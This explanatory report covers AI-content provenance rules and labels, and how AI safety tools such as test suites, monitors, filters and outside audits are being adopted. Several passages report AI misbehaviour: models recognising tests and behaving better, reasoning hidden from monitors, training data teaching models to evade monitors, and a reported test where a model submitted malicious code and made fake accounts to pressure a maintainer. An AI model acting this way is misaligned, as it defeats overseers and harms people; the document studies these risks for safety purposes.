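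AI companies can add Content Credentials cheaply because their own servers produce the files. They can also point to the credentials when politicians ask what they are doing about deepfakes. But customers may not want their work to show that AI helped make it, so a company that labels its output risks losing them to one that doesn't. A law that covers every company reduces that risk.

### How phones made the label harder to interpret

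Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, released in 2025, added Content Credentials only to photographs edited with AI. PetaPixel called this backwards, because the system's original purpose was to show that a photograph was real. An unedited picture from the phone had no credentials, just like a fake made with a tool that doesn't add them.

Content Credentials on a Galaxy S25 picture indicate AI editing, but Google's Pixel 10 signs ordinary photographs, so on a Pixel 10 picture they may only indicate that a camera took it. A viewer who sees just a small symbol has to open the record to tell which is true. Six of the 15 signed images in IPTC's July count came from OpenAI, so anyone who took the symbol as a sign of a real photograph would often have been wrong.

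PetaPixel argues that the industry should focus on proving that real photographs are real, because proving that a picture is fake is much harder. That is the better goal for catching deliberate deception, but people replace cameras slowly, whereas an AI company can start marking every new image with one software update. Labelling AI pictures first was therefore quicker, though it made the symbol's meaning less clear.

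### What European and Californian law requires

Until August 2026, most of these decisions were voluntary. The European Union's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act now impose duties on several of the companies involved:

| Date | Where | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | European Union | Providers of new generative AI systems | Mark AI-made text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them |
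| 2 August 2026 | California | AI providers with more than a million monthly users | Offer a free tool for checking whether an image, video or recording came from their system |
| 2 December 2026 | European Union | Providers of systems already on the market | Start marking their output too |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data, show it to users and let them inspect it |
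| 2028 | California | Makers of cameras and other recording devices | Meet their own provenance requirements |

The EU AI Act's transparency duties took effect in August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), even though a July amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that the amendment gave only existing systems extra time to add marks. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

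Under a separate European duty, organisations that use AI to make content must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-made text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission explains that the text rule doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

The European Commission also backs a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Signing is a promise, much like joining the Content Authenticity Initiative, but a legal duty applies whether or not a company signs. Signatories can rely on the code's measures, while other companies must show national authorities that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026 and 266 by 18 November, according to the Commission. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

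California's AI Transparency Act was originally due to take effect in January 2026. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports that an amendment moved the start to August and added rules for platforms. Makers of recording devices are the last to be covered, according to the schedule in National Law Review's *California’s Ongoing AI Regulation* (2026).

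California's platform rule matters most for the failures that Indicator found. European law requires a mark in the file, but the duties the Commission describes apply to companies that provide AI systems and organisations that publish the results, not to a social network that carries someone else's post. Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for large online platforms* says that California's rule will require platforms to show clearly whether AI made or altered a post.

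California's experience with Global Privacy Control suggests that the new duties will improve compliance but not make it complete. Three years after the state required websites to honour that signal, fewer than half of those measured did so. Indicator could test the platform rule by repeating its audit in early 2027, posting the same files from California and from a state without such a law.

### How Anthropic began marking text

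Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says the company is adding marks to the output of its Claude AI models to comply with the EU's AI Act. This is the clearest evidence that the law has changed behaviour. When Claude creates a supported file, such as a PNG image, it attaches Content Credentials. Text has no equivalent place for a signed record, so Anthropic hides a statistical pattern in Claude's choice of words.

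A language model often has several words that would do equally well, such as "overcast" or "grey", and it normally uses a random number to choose between them. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match it more often than chance would explain.

In a simplified version, each choice is between two equally good words. Over 20 choices, text written with the key would match the key every time, while a person's text would match about ten times, and all 20 times in only about one case in a million. Over five choices, a person's text would match every time in one case in 32, so the method works badly on short passages.

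Editing weakens the pattern gradually. If a marked text contained 40 such choices and someone replaced half the words at random, about 30 would still match. A person's text would match at least 30 of the 40 by chance about once in 900 cases, so a university that checked 100,000 human-written essays and flagged those with 30 or more matches would wrongly flag about 110.

The mark can show only that Claude was probably involved, which critics consider too crude. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that press officers' own drafts could end up with an AI mark if they use Claude to tidy them up. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Act exempts text that AI has only proofread, while an article written entirely by AI can appear without a visible label. Such an article needs no label if someone has reviewed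 it and taken responsibility for it, but this exemption covers only what publishers must tell readers. The AI provider has a separate duty to add the hidden mark.

Anthropic replies that proofreading changes few words, so it often leaves too little of the pattern to detect. That answer doesn't apply to translation, where Claude chooses every word. Techdirt worries that people writing in a second language and some disabled people may rely on AI to express their own ideas and then face the same suspicion as someone who passes off an AI essay as their own.

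Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that detection of the text mark is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, and for selected companies with legal duties of their own. Anyone can check files with a free tool. Restricting the text detector makes it harder for people to test edits until the mark disappears, but most readers get no direct benefit as a result.

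The law has also affected older models and countries outside Europe. In August, Anthropic was still working on marks for models released before the law took effect. By early December, its list of marked models included several older ones, although some of these may not produce reliable marks when a developer changes the settings that control word choice. Anthropic applies the marks worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit them to one region.

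### Apple's Reference Image

In September 2026, Apple introduced its own way to prove that a photograph is real. Reference Image is an optional mode for the main camera on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) designed it separately from C2PA's standard, and it works in five main steps:

1. **Restart the sensor.** When the user selects Reference mode, the camera sensor restarts in a state that prevents its own software from altering the picture.
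2. **Sign the pixels.** The sensor signs the raw data immediately after capture, before the phone's operating system receives it. A separate security chip signs details such as the zoom.
3. **Limit the time.** The phone regularly collects signed timestamps from Apple, on average every 15 minutes. The last one before the photograph gives the earliest possible time, and a new one collected afterwards gives the latest.
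4. **Develop the picture.** If the user chooses, the phone sends this "digital negative" to Apple's servers. They check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable, and sign the result.
5. **Compare.** The Photos app shows the reference image beside the ordinary photograph, which the user can edit freely.

The mode works offline, but the recorded time becomes less precise. If a photographer's phone last collected a timestamp at 10:00 and next connects at 16:00, the record can show only that she took the picture during those six hours.

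The design addresses several weaknesses that researchers found in cameras using C2PA. Signing at the sensor makes it much harder to feed an AI-made picture into the camera's software. Apple also puts the same signature on every reference image, so viewers can't use it to link two pictures to one phone. If Apple discovers a fraud, it can cancel the affected images without revealing who took them. It designed the servers so that its own staff can't see the photographs.

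Apple argues that C2PA's approach is vulnerable because it adds a record after capture and then depends on every later editing program. That criticism is partly fair, but the systems have different purposes. Apple's Reference Image shows what a sensor recorded, whereas C2PA can also describe edits, name a publisher and identify pictures made by AI.

A genuine sensor can still record something misleading. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports two objections from developers: someone could photograph a screen, and the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Apple runs an AI check for images that don't match its sensors' physical characteristics, but Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the check detects photos of screens.

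The reference image also keeps everything the photographer later removes from the main picture. If she blurs a protester's face, the face is still visible in the reference image, so sharing the proof could expose him.

### A better camera or a second standard?

Gregory's organisation, WITNESS, had been asking phone makers for an optional proof mode since 2014, and he welcomes Apple's version as the most reliable yet. Apple makes the sensor, the phone and the photo app, so it could provide the mode without waiting for a newspaper or social network. The mode is also useful on its own, because a photographer can show an editor the reference image even if no website displays it.

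Its reach will be limited at first because it works only on Apple's most expensive phones and the user must turn it on before taking the picture. Someone who suddenly sees police beating a man may not think to turn it on.

The audits provide the strongest reason to worry about a separate system. Pinterest missed Google's images because it couldn't read one form of a standard it already supported. Apple's format adds another kind of record for platforms and publishers to read, and many of them haven't finished adding the first. It also lets Apple alone decide which phones can make reference images and which images to cancel, whereas C2PA's members share control of their standard.

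Apple's system will probably still do more good than harm in the next few years. Photographs from conflicts and crime scenes need strong proof, and C2PA cameras have been weakest at providing it. Few people are likely to use the mode for everyday pictures, so it shouldn't do much to divide the ordinary labelling of social media posts. The risk would grow if Apple made reference images routine on all iPhones but let people check them mostly in its own apps.

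The two systems could also work together. A newspaper could publish an edited photograph with Content Credentials that point to Apple's reference image as the original, if Apple and C2PA agreed on how to record the link. Apple made a similar compromise when it worked with Google on encrypted chats between iPhones and Android phones.

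## AI safety tools after release, 2023 to 2026

AI safety tools, meaning software and methods for testing, monitoring, filtering or auditing AI systems, might spread much faster than encrypted email did. AI developers control their models much as Apple controls its phones, to which it could add a proof mode without waiting for anyone else to act. If Anthropic decides to monitor Claude for signs of misbehaviour, it can cover every user at once without any of them installing anything.

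But that is true only of tools that the developers use themselves. Others need thousands of businesses to adopt them, or the public:

| Who has to adopt it | Examples | What routine use looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A few AI developers | Tests before release, monitors, outside audits | A bad result can delay a release or stop a model mid-task |
| Thousands of companies that build products on AI models | Filter models, shared moderation tools, certification | The filter checks live messages and someone deals with what it flags |
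| The public | AI fact-checkers and forecasting tools, labels on AI-made media | People consult the tool before they believe or decide something |

### Tests and monitors inside AI companies

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released its testing software Inspect in May 2024. An Inspect test combines a set of tasks, a method for getting a model to attempt them, and a scorer that grades the results. Anyone can reuse these parts, so one laboratory can run another's test without rebuilding it.

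Inspect is free and runs on users' own computers, so the institute can't see how many tests people run. Download counts are a poor substitute. One company's servers might reinstall the software every time an engineer changes some code. At 50 times a day, that would be more than 18,000 downloads a year. Another company could download it once and use it to test every model it releases.

Some organisations have replaced their own software with Inspect or built new tools on it. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, moved its main measurements from its own software to Inspect. Anthropic used Inspect to build Petri, which uses one AI model to probe the behaviour of another. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a second version of Petri, released in January 2026, with 70 new scenarios and changes that make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being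 tested. These examples show that specialists use Inspect routinely, but not how often a bad test result delays a release.

A monitor that runs while customers use a model is closer to what most people would call protection. Most monitors read what the model writes, including the reasoning it writes out before answering. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this may stop working well, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

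Auditors can instead examine the model's activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. One method translates these numbers into ordinary language. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, this method showed during a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had recognised it was being tested, though its written output didn't mention this. Auditors need to know this because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users.

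Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translations in production, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They have reached routine use there before anyone has shown that they work well enough to rely on, the reverse of what happened to PGP.

Anthropic began using activation monitors quickly partly because it employs the people who build them. Jack Lindsey's team can work directly with the colleagues who train and release Claude, whereas the coordinators of Osale.ee, Estonia's public consultation site, had to persuade officials in other ministries to use it. An outside group with an equally good monitor would first need access to the model's activations, which companies don't normally share.

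### Filters for companies that use the models

A filter model is an AI model that checks whether a user's message or another model's reply breaks a set of rules. Meta released one called Llama Guard in December 2023, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. Companies using the OpenAI model supply their own written policy, so a games site and a medical service can apply different rules without training a new filter.

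Anyone can download these models and run them privately, so download counts, like those for Inspect, don't measure how much the models are used. A student who tries a filter once and a company that checks every message with it each count as one download.

Running a filter costs much more than downloading one. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, 1,000 of which are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 900 harmful messages and 9,990 harmless ones. If each flagged message takes a person a minute to check, the service needs about 23 full-time reviewers every day. It could block flagged messages automatically instead, but then over 90% of the blocked messages would be harmless.

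The computing also costs money. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI said that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of the total computing for some of its recent launches. OpenAI saves money by running small, fast classifiers first and sending only some of the content to the slower model. A start-up can do the same but needs an engineer to build and maintain the system.

ROOST tries to spread such costs by giving away moderation tools that smaller services would struggle to build. The non-profit launched in February 2025 with backing from companies including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. One of its tools, Osprey, began as Discord's own system for spotting abuse, and checks activity against rules that staff write. Discord had a reason to pay for it before anyone else used it, much as companies first installed SSH to protect their own computers. But a smaller service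 that uses Osprey still has to write the rules and employ someone to act on the results.

Companies may have a stronger reason to pay for certification, because it can help them sell. Many business customers ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor describes how well a company protects data. Desai (2026) reports in *Schellman CEO* that the American accountants' association and a company called AIUC now offer SOC 2 examinations together with a certificate for AI agents, which includes new tests every quarter. A certificate can spread without a law if enough large customers insist on it. But Desai's firm sells this kind of service, and a product launch isn't evidence that anyone has bought the product.

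Tools for the public depend on more people than other AI safety tools do, and they have the weakest record so far. Labels on AI-made media are the best-measured example. In a March 2026 test, Instagram labeled only 14% of the images.

### Outside audits and the White House accord

An outside audit of an AI developer is a clear case of adoption by an institution. One engineer can use a software tool without anyone else noticing, but an audit requires a budget, staff to answer questions, access to confidential systems and someone senior who has to read the result.

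On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that each company promised to set up internal controls, have an independent outsider assess them, and form a board committee to evaluate the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Duball calls the accord a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

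The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
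| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance |

The controls are partly meant to ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the end of January, outsiders should be able to check whether each company has a team, an auditor and a set of standards, which is more than most pledges offer.

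But a company can meet every deadline without learning anything new about its models. Stan points out that the accord doesn't say when auditors must finish. Desai adds that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by hiring a firm that helped design the controls being checked, or by giving a team of specialists full access for months. If the auditor agrees to examine only a few risks, customers may also mistake a clean report for approval of the whole system.

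The accord lets the company decide what to do about a bad report. Join's petitions similarly required ministries to answer but not to agree. But the ministries had to explain themselves to the petitioners, whereas these reports go to a committee of the company's own board. NPR notes that the companies were already taking or had already promised some of the measures, so a count of compliant companies in February would overstate what the accord changed.

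### What an auditor with deep access could publish

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's, after several reviews of the company's risk reports over the previous year. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. Anthropic said evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and should be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company. The METR team had six members, who worked in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

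Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

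Readers of the assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where they would most want to check it. But the agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and METR did so at the top of the report. Readers therefore know which conclusions rest on hidden evidence, which they can't tell from an ordinary company safety report.

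In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) had argued in September that METR could not do the job Amodei described. METR acknowledges in its own reports that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. METR also has few staff for such a task, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

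The objection that embedded evaluators lack authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks, but an AI company can dismiss its evaluators, which a bank can't do to its supervisors. METR's report disclosed redactions that don't flatter Anthropic, which counts against the idea that METR's closeness to the company would keep it quiet. But even an honest evaluator with unusually good access can only report what it finds, because it lacks a regulator's power to stop anything.

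### Amodei's proposed law and the objections to it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that voluntary measures aren't enough. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies that develop the most advanced models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises its five parts:

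1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began training an advanced model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even internal use, through a defined legal process.
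3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every such company would have to give outsiders roughly the access its employees have.
4. **Speed limits.** A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help develop the next one, so that AI systems can't keep improving one another without people involved.
5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

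*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the wait Amodei proposes for all companies at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposes. That gap is roughly what one would expect if waiting puts a company at a disadvantage to rivals that don't wait. A law would remove most of that disadvantage among the companies it covers. For developers in China, Amodei relies mainly on export controls and better security.

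David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. He wrote that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but don't work for the many small custom models that businesses are building. A fixed cost does weigh more on a small company. If audits and evaluators cost $3 million a year, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $30 billion and half of revenue for one that brings in $6 million.

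Whether Sacks's objection applies depends mostly on which companies and models the law covers. Amodei's five parts are aimed at "frontier" models and companies, and a law could exempt everyone else. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks's argument would be much stronger against a law that treated every business adapting an existing model as a developer. But a generous exemption could leave out smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about these, particularly the ones that people can download and alter until few safeguards are left.

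Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September, worries about leaving large companies in charge, whereas Sacks worries about rules that burden small ones. Karpf agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should regulate itself. When Amodei proposed slowing the AI race, Anthropic was ahead in it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Clear legal standards and auditors not chosen by the companies would address much of Karpf's complaint but little of Sacks's.

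Amodei's proposal to make outside checks compulsory isn't law. An earlier attempt, a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* dated 2 June, includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive legislation. One professor told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto it, while another thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

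### When tools are cheap but trust is scarce

AI may soon make many of these tools easy to build. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought, a research group that studies how society might handle rapid AI progress, considers what that would mean for tools that help people work out what is true, such as AI fact-checkers and forecasters. The paper's argument also applies to much other safety software.

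Forethought says the main limit on these tools changes over time. Two years earlier, it was the quality of the underlying AI models. Now it is the effort needed to build the tools, since many useful ones could work with existing models but nobody has built them. As AI takes over more research and programming, Forethought expects that anyone with enough computing power will be able to supply that effort quickly. That will leave shortages of computing power, evidence about whether a tool's answers are right, and people's willingness to adopt and trust it.

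Making a tool cheaper to install could help widespread adoption much more than making it cheaper to develop. Suppose a tool costs $1 million to develop, and each of 1,000 companies spends $20,000 fitting it into its systems and training staff. The total is $21 million. If AI reduces the development cost by 99%, the total falls by less than 5%. If AI can also do most of the fitting, and brings that cost down to $2,000 per company, the total falls to about $2 million.

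Some obstacles to adoption don't get easier to overcome as software improves. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) suggests building trusted brands and preparing important institutions to adopt tools before the tools exist. The experience of Madrid and Estonia supports preparing institutions, since officials there had no settled way to use what their websites collected. But it is difficult to prepare an organisation for software when nobody can show it a working version yet.

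Forethought warns mainly about what it calls "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust, and they tend to trust tools that many others use. A mediocre fact-checker released early could therefore remain widely used after better ones appear, particularly if it recommends itself and disparages its rivals. Someone with a political agenda could also build a biased fact-checker that looks neutral.

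Suppose people value a fact-checker for its accuracy and for how many others accept its verdicts. The established one is worth 4 for accuracy plus 5 when everyone uses it, for a total of 9. A rival is worth 7 for accuracy and would be worth 12 if everyone switched. But the first person to switch gets only 7, so nobody does. About 20% of users would have to switch together before the rival became the better choice for each of them.

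The history of Wi-Fi security suggests that lock-in needn't be permanent. Researchers could demonstrate the flaw in the original, widely used system by breaking into a network, and the industry replaced it. No comparable test can prove that a fact-checker's judgements are slightly slanted. Lock-in is therefore more worrying for tools that settle political disputes than for forecasting tools, whose right and wrong predictions anyone can count.

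Forethought recommends getting good early versions of tools into use rather than waiting. Some tool will have the advantage of being first, and if everyone who worries about undeserved trust holds back, that advantage will go to less scrupulous builders. Forethought also recommends making tools open to inspection, so that outsiders can settle arguments about which deserve trust. It suggests that organisations with less money concentrate on evaluating other people's tools, which is cheaper than building them.

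### What 123 verified libraries ask of their users

Forethought's view is a forecast, but it can be partly tested against a project that Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October 2026. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't, for every input the proof covers. This used to take years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In the project, Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found in them.

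The two efforts aren't directly comparable, because the seL4 team proved much more than a few security properties of its program. But nobody would have paid experts to prove such properties for 123 free libraries, so AI made the proofs far cheaper.

The proofs are also unusually easy to trust because a separate program checks every step, so users don't have to rely on Claude or Anthropic for the logic. The shortage of evidence that Forethought describes hardly applies here, which probably explains why AI has done so well at writing proofs.

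The amount of work adoption takes depends on the adopter. A company that uses one of the libraries can get a bug fix through an ordinary update without knowing that a proof exists, much as WhatsApp's users got encryption. The volunteers who maintain the library have more to do. They must review the fixes, and whenever they change code that a proof covers, someone has to check that the proof still holds and repair it if it doesn't. AI may also be able to do the repairs, but someone has to run it and pay for it. OpenSSL had about one full-time developer when Heartbleed appeared, and a project that short of staff could easily let its proofs go out of date.

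Users also need to understand what a proof leaves out. One of the examples shows that certain test programs, built from a library for RISC-V chips, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof covers only programs that run one task at a time. A product that runs several tasks at once with the same library could still fail, and its developers would have to read the details to know that.

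AI has nearly eliminated the work of producing a first proof, and users who only install updates have almost nothing to do. People still have to maintain the proofs and work out whether they apply to a particular product. Most safety tools for AI models are in a worse position, because nobody can write a precise statement that a model is honest and have a program check it.

### How well the earlier cases fit

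The clearest difference from PGP is how many adopters are needed. Outside audits of the most advanced developers need agreement from perhaps a dozen companies, and six have signed the accord. The browser makers that pushed websites towards HTTPS were a similarly small group. Filters for businesses are more like website certificates before Let's Encrypt, since thousands of owners each have to spend time and money on something that mostly protects other people.

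Having only a few adopters isn't enough if safety depends on every one of them. When one browser maker ignores a security feature, its own users bear most of the risk. Amodei argues that a single AI company that defects could put the public at risk even if all the others behave well. Anderson and Moore's example of a city wall is similar, because the city's safety depends on whichever family makes the least effort. If each of six companies independently has a 95% chance of keeping up its safety practices for a year, the chance that all six do is about 74%. With twelve companies, it falls to 54%. Amazon and Microsoft also develop models but didn't sign the accord.

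Network effects are weaker for AI safety tools than they were for encrypted messaging, because a company can benefit from a monitor or a test before other companies adopt it. Anthropic's monitors are useful even if Google hasn't installed the same ones. Shared testing software does have a network effect, since each test someone writes for Inspect makes it more useful to everyone else, but a laboratory benefits from running its own tests on it from the first day.

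Whether a developer takes precautions also depends on its competitors. A developer that delays a model for extra tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, so the first to be careful risks the most. Amodei describes an opposing pressure he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. His account is plausible because AI researchers are scarce and have many offers. But he is describing his own company's influence from memory, and the 14-day wait suggests that competition for recruits can make companies only so cautious.

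It is harder to say who benefits and who bears the burden. Most of the harm from a serious AI accident would fall on outsiders, as it did when infected home computers were used to attack other people's websites. Developers still have their own reasons to spend on safety. OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Announcing such delays may improve a company's reputation, but the delays also give rivals time to gain ground.

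Failures of AI safety tools are often less visible than those of earlier tools. A resident can see an unrepaired pothole, and anyone could confirm the Heartbleed flaw once researchers found it, though it had gone unnoticed for two years. If a model behaves well in tests but badly in use, its developer may wrongly conclude from the tests that the safety tool works. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. This failure came to light because the institute was studying the model. A company could have similar failures in its internal use and never publish them, which is the main practical argument for compulsory incident reports.

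The earlier technologies also had far more time to spread. Thaler and Aboba advised waiting five to ten years before calling an internet protocol a failure, and HTTPS took about five years to become nearly universal in Chrome. Lindsey's team now plans for results within 18 months. When the accord's signatories agreed on dates in December, they gave themselves 28 days to hire an auditor. A monitor designed for one model may need new tests when that model is replaced, so a tool that takes five years to spread could be obsolete before most companies have it.

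These differences make Global Privacy Control a closer precedent for audits than PGP. Each company can adopt audits on its own at a bearable cost, but many will do the minimum unless someone checks. California found it hard to check hundreds of thousands of websites. Checking a dozen AI developers should be much easier, if inspectors have a legal right to see the evidence.

### Why the comparison may mislead

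PGP, Content Credentials and the participation sites work, but many people don't use them. For much of AI safety, it isn't yet clear that the tools work. Anthropic found in a test that its audits before release can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, but a model that did so covertly would be a harder test. Unlike the email users who ignored PGP, a developer that hesitates to depend on an unreliable monitor has reason to doubt the tool, so the right response may be more research instead of more promotion.

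Many safety tools also serve the people who buy them, which makes the public-good problem much smaller than it was for encrypted email. A bank that lets an AI agent move money wants to know whether the agent follows instructions, even if other banks don't check theirs. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the market to supply the most profitable applications soon after they become possible, so extra effort might bring those forward by only weeks or months. On this view, AI monitoring will spread as SSH did, and worrying about adoption is a distraction. The argument is strong for everyday failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, but weaker for rare disasters that mostly hurt outsiders, because a bank has little reason to pay for protection against a model helping someone else's customer make a weapon.

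Publishing the details of an AI safety tool can weaken it, whereas publishing PGP's code didn't help anyone read messages encrypted with it. AI models learn from public text, and the paper highlights from May and June describe research in which training data about monitors and test design led models to evade the monitors and to score as safer than they were. A safety team may therefore have good reason to keep some details of a monitor private, even though secrecy makes the monitor harder for other companies to adopt and for outsiders to check. Developers can try to keep such details out of their training data, but this gets harder as more people use and discuss the tool.

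Wide adoption of a weak tool can also do harm. Suppose a company deploys AI agents in 100 sensitive jobs, and ten of them would each cause a serious accident. A monitor that stops half of these cuts accidents from ten to five. But if the monitor makes managers confident enough to deploy agents in 300 such jobs, with the same share of bad ones, there will be 15 accidents, more than the ten with 100 agents and no monitor. Gyges similarly argues that a weak audit could take the place of a real one and undermine attempts at oversight in general.

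Some tools could do harm by working as intended. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that software that helps groups coordinate could also help a small clique gain power over everyone else. A Forethought podcast discusses whether such tools would favour healthy cooperation or collusion. Better negotiation software might help AI companies agree to slow down together, but it might also help them fix prices.

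A good testing tool can become less useful when every auditor relies on it. If two auditors each miss a fifth of serious faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 4%. If they run the same tests, they may miss the same faults, and the second audit may add nothing. A shared tool such as Inspect makes results easier to compare and saves laboratories from repeating work, but auditors who share it still need to write some of their own tests.
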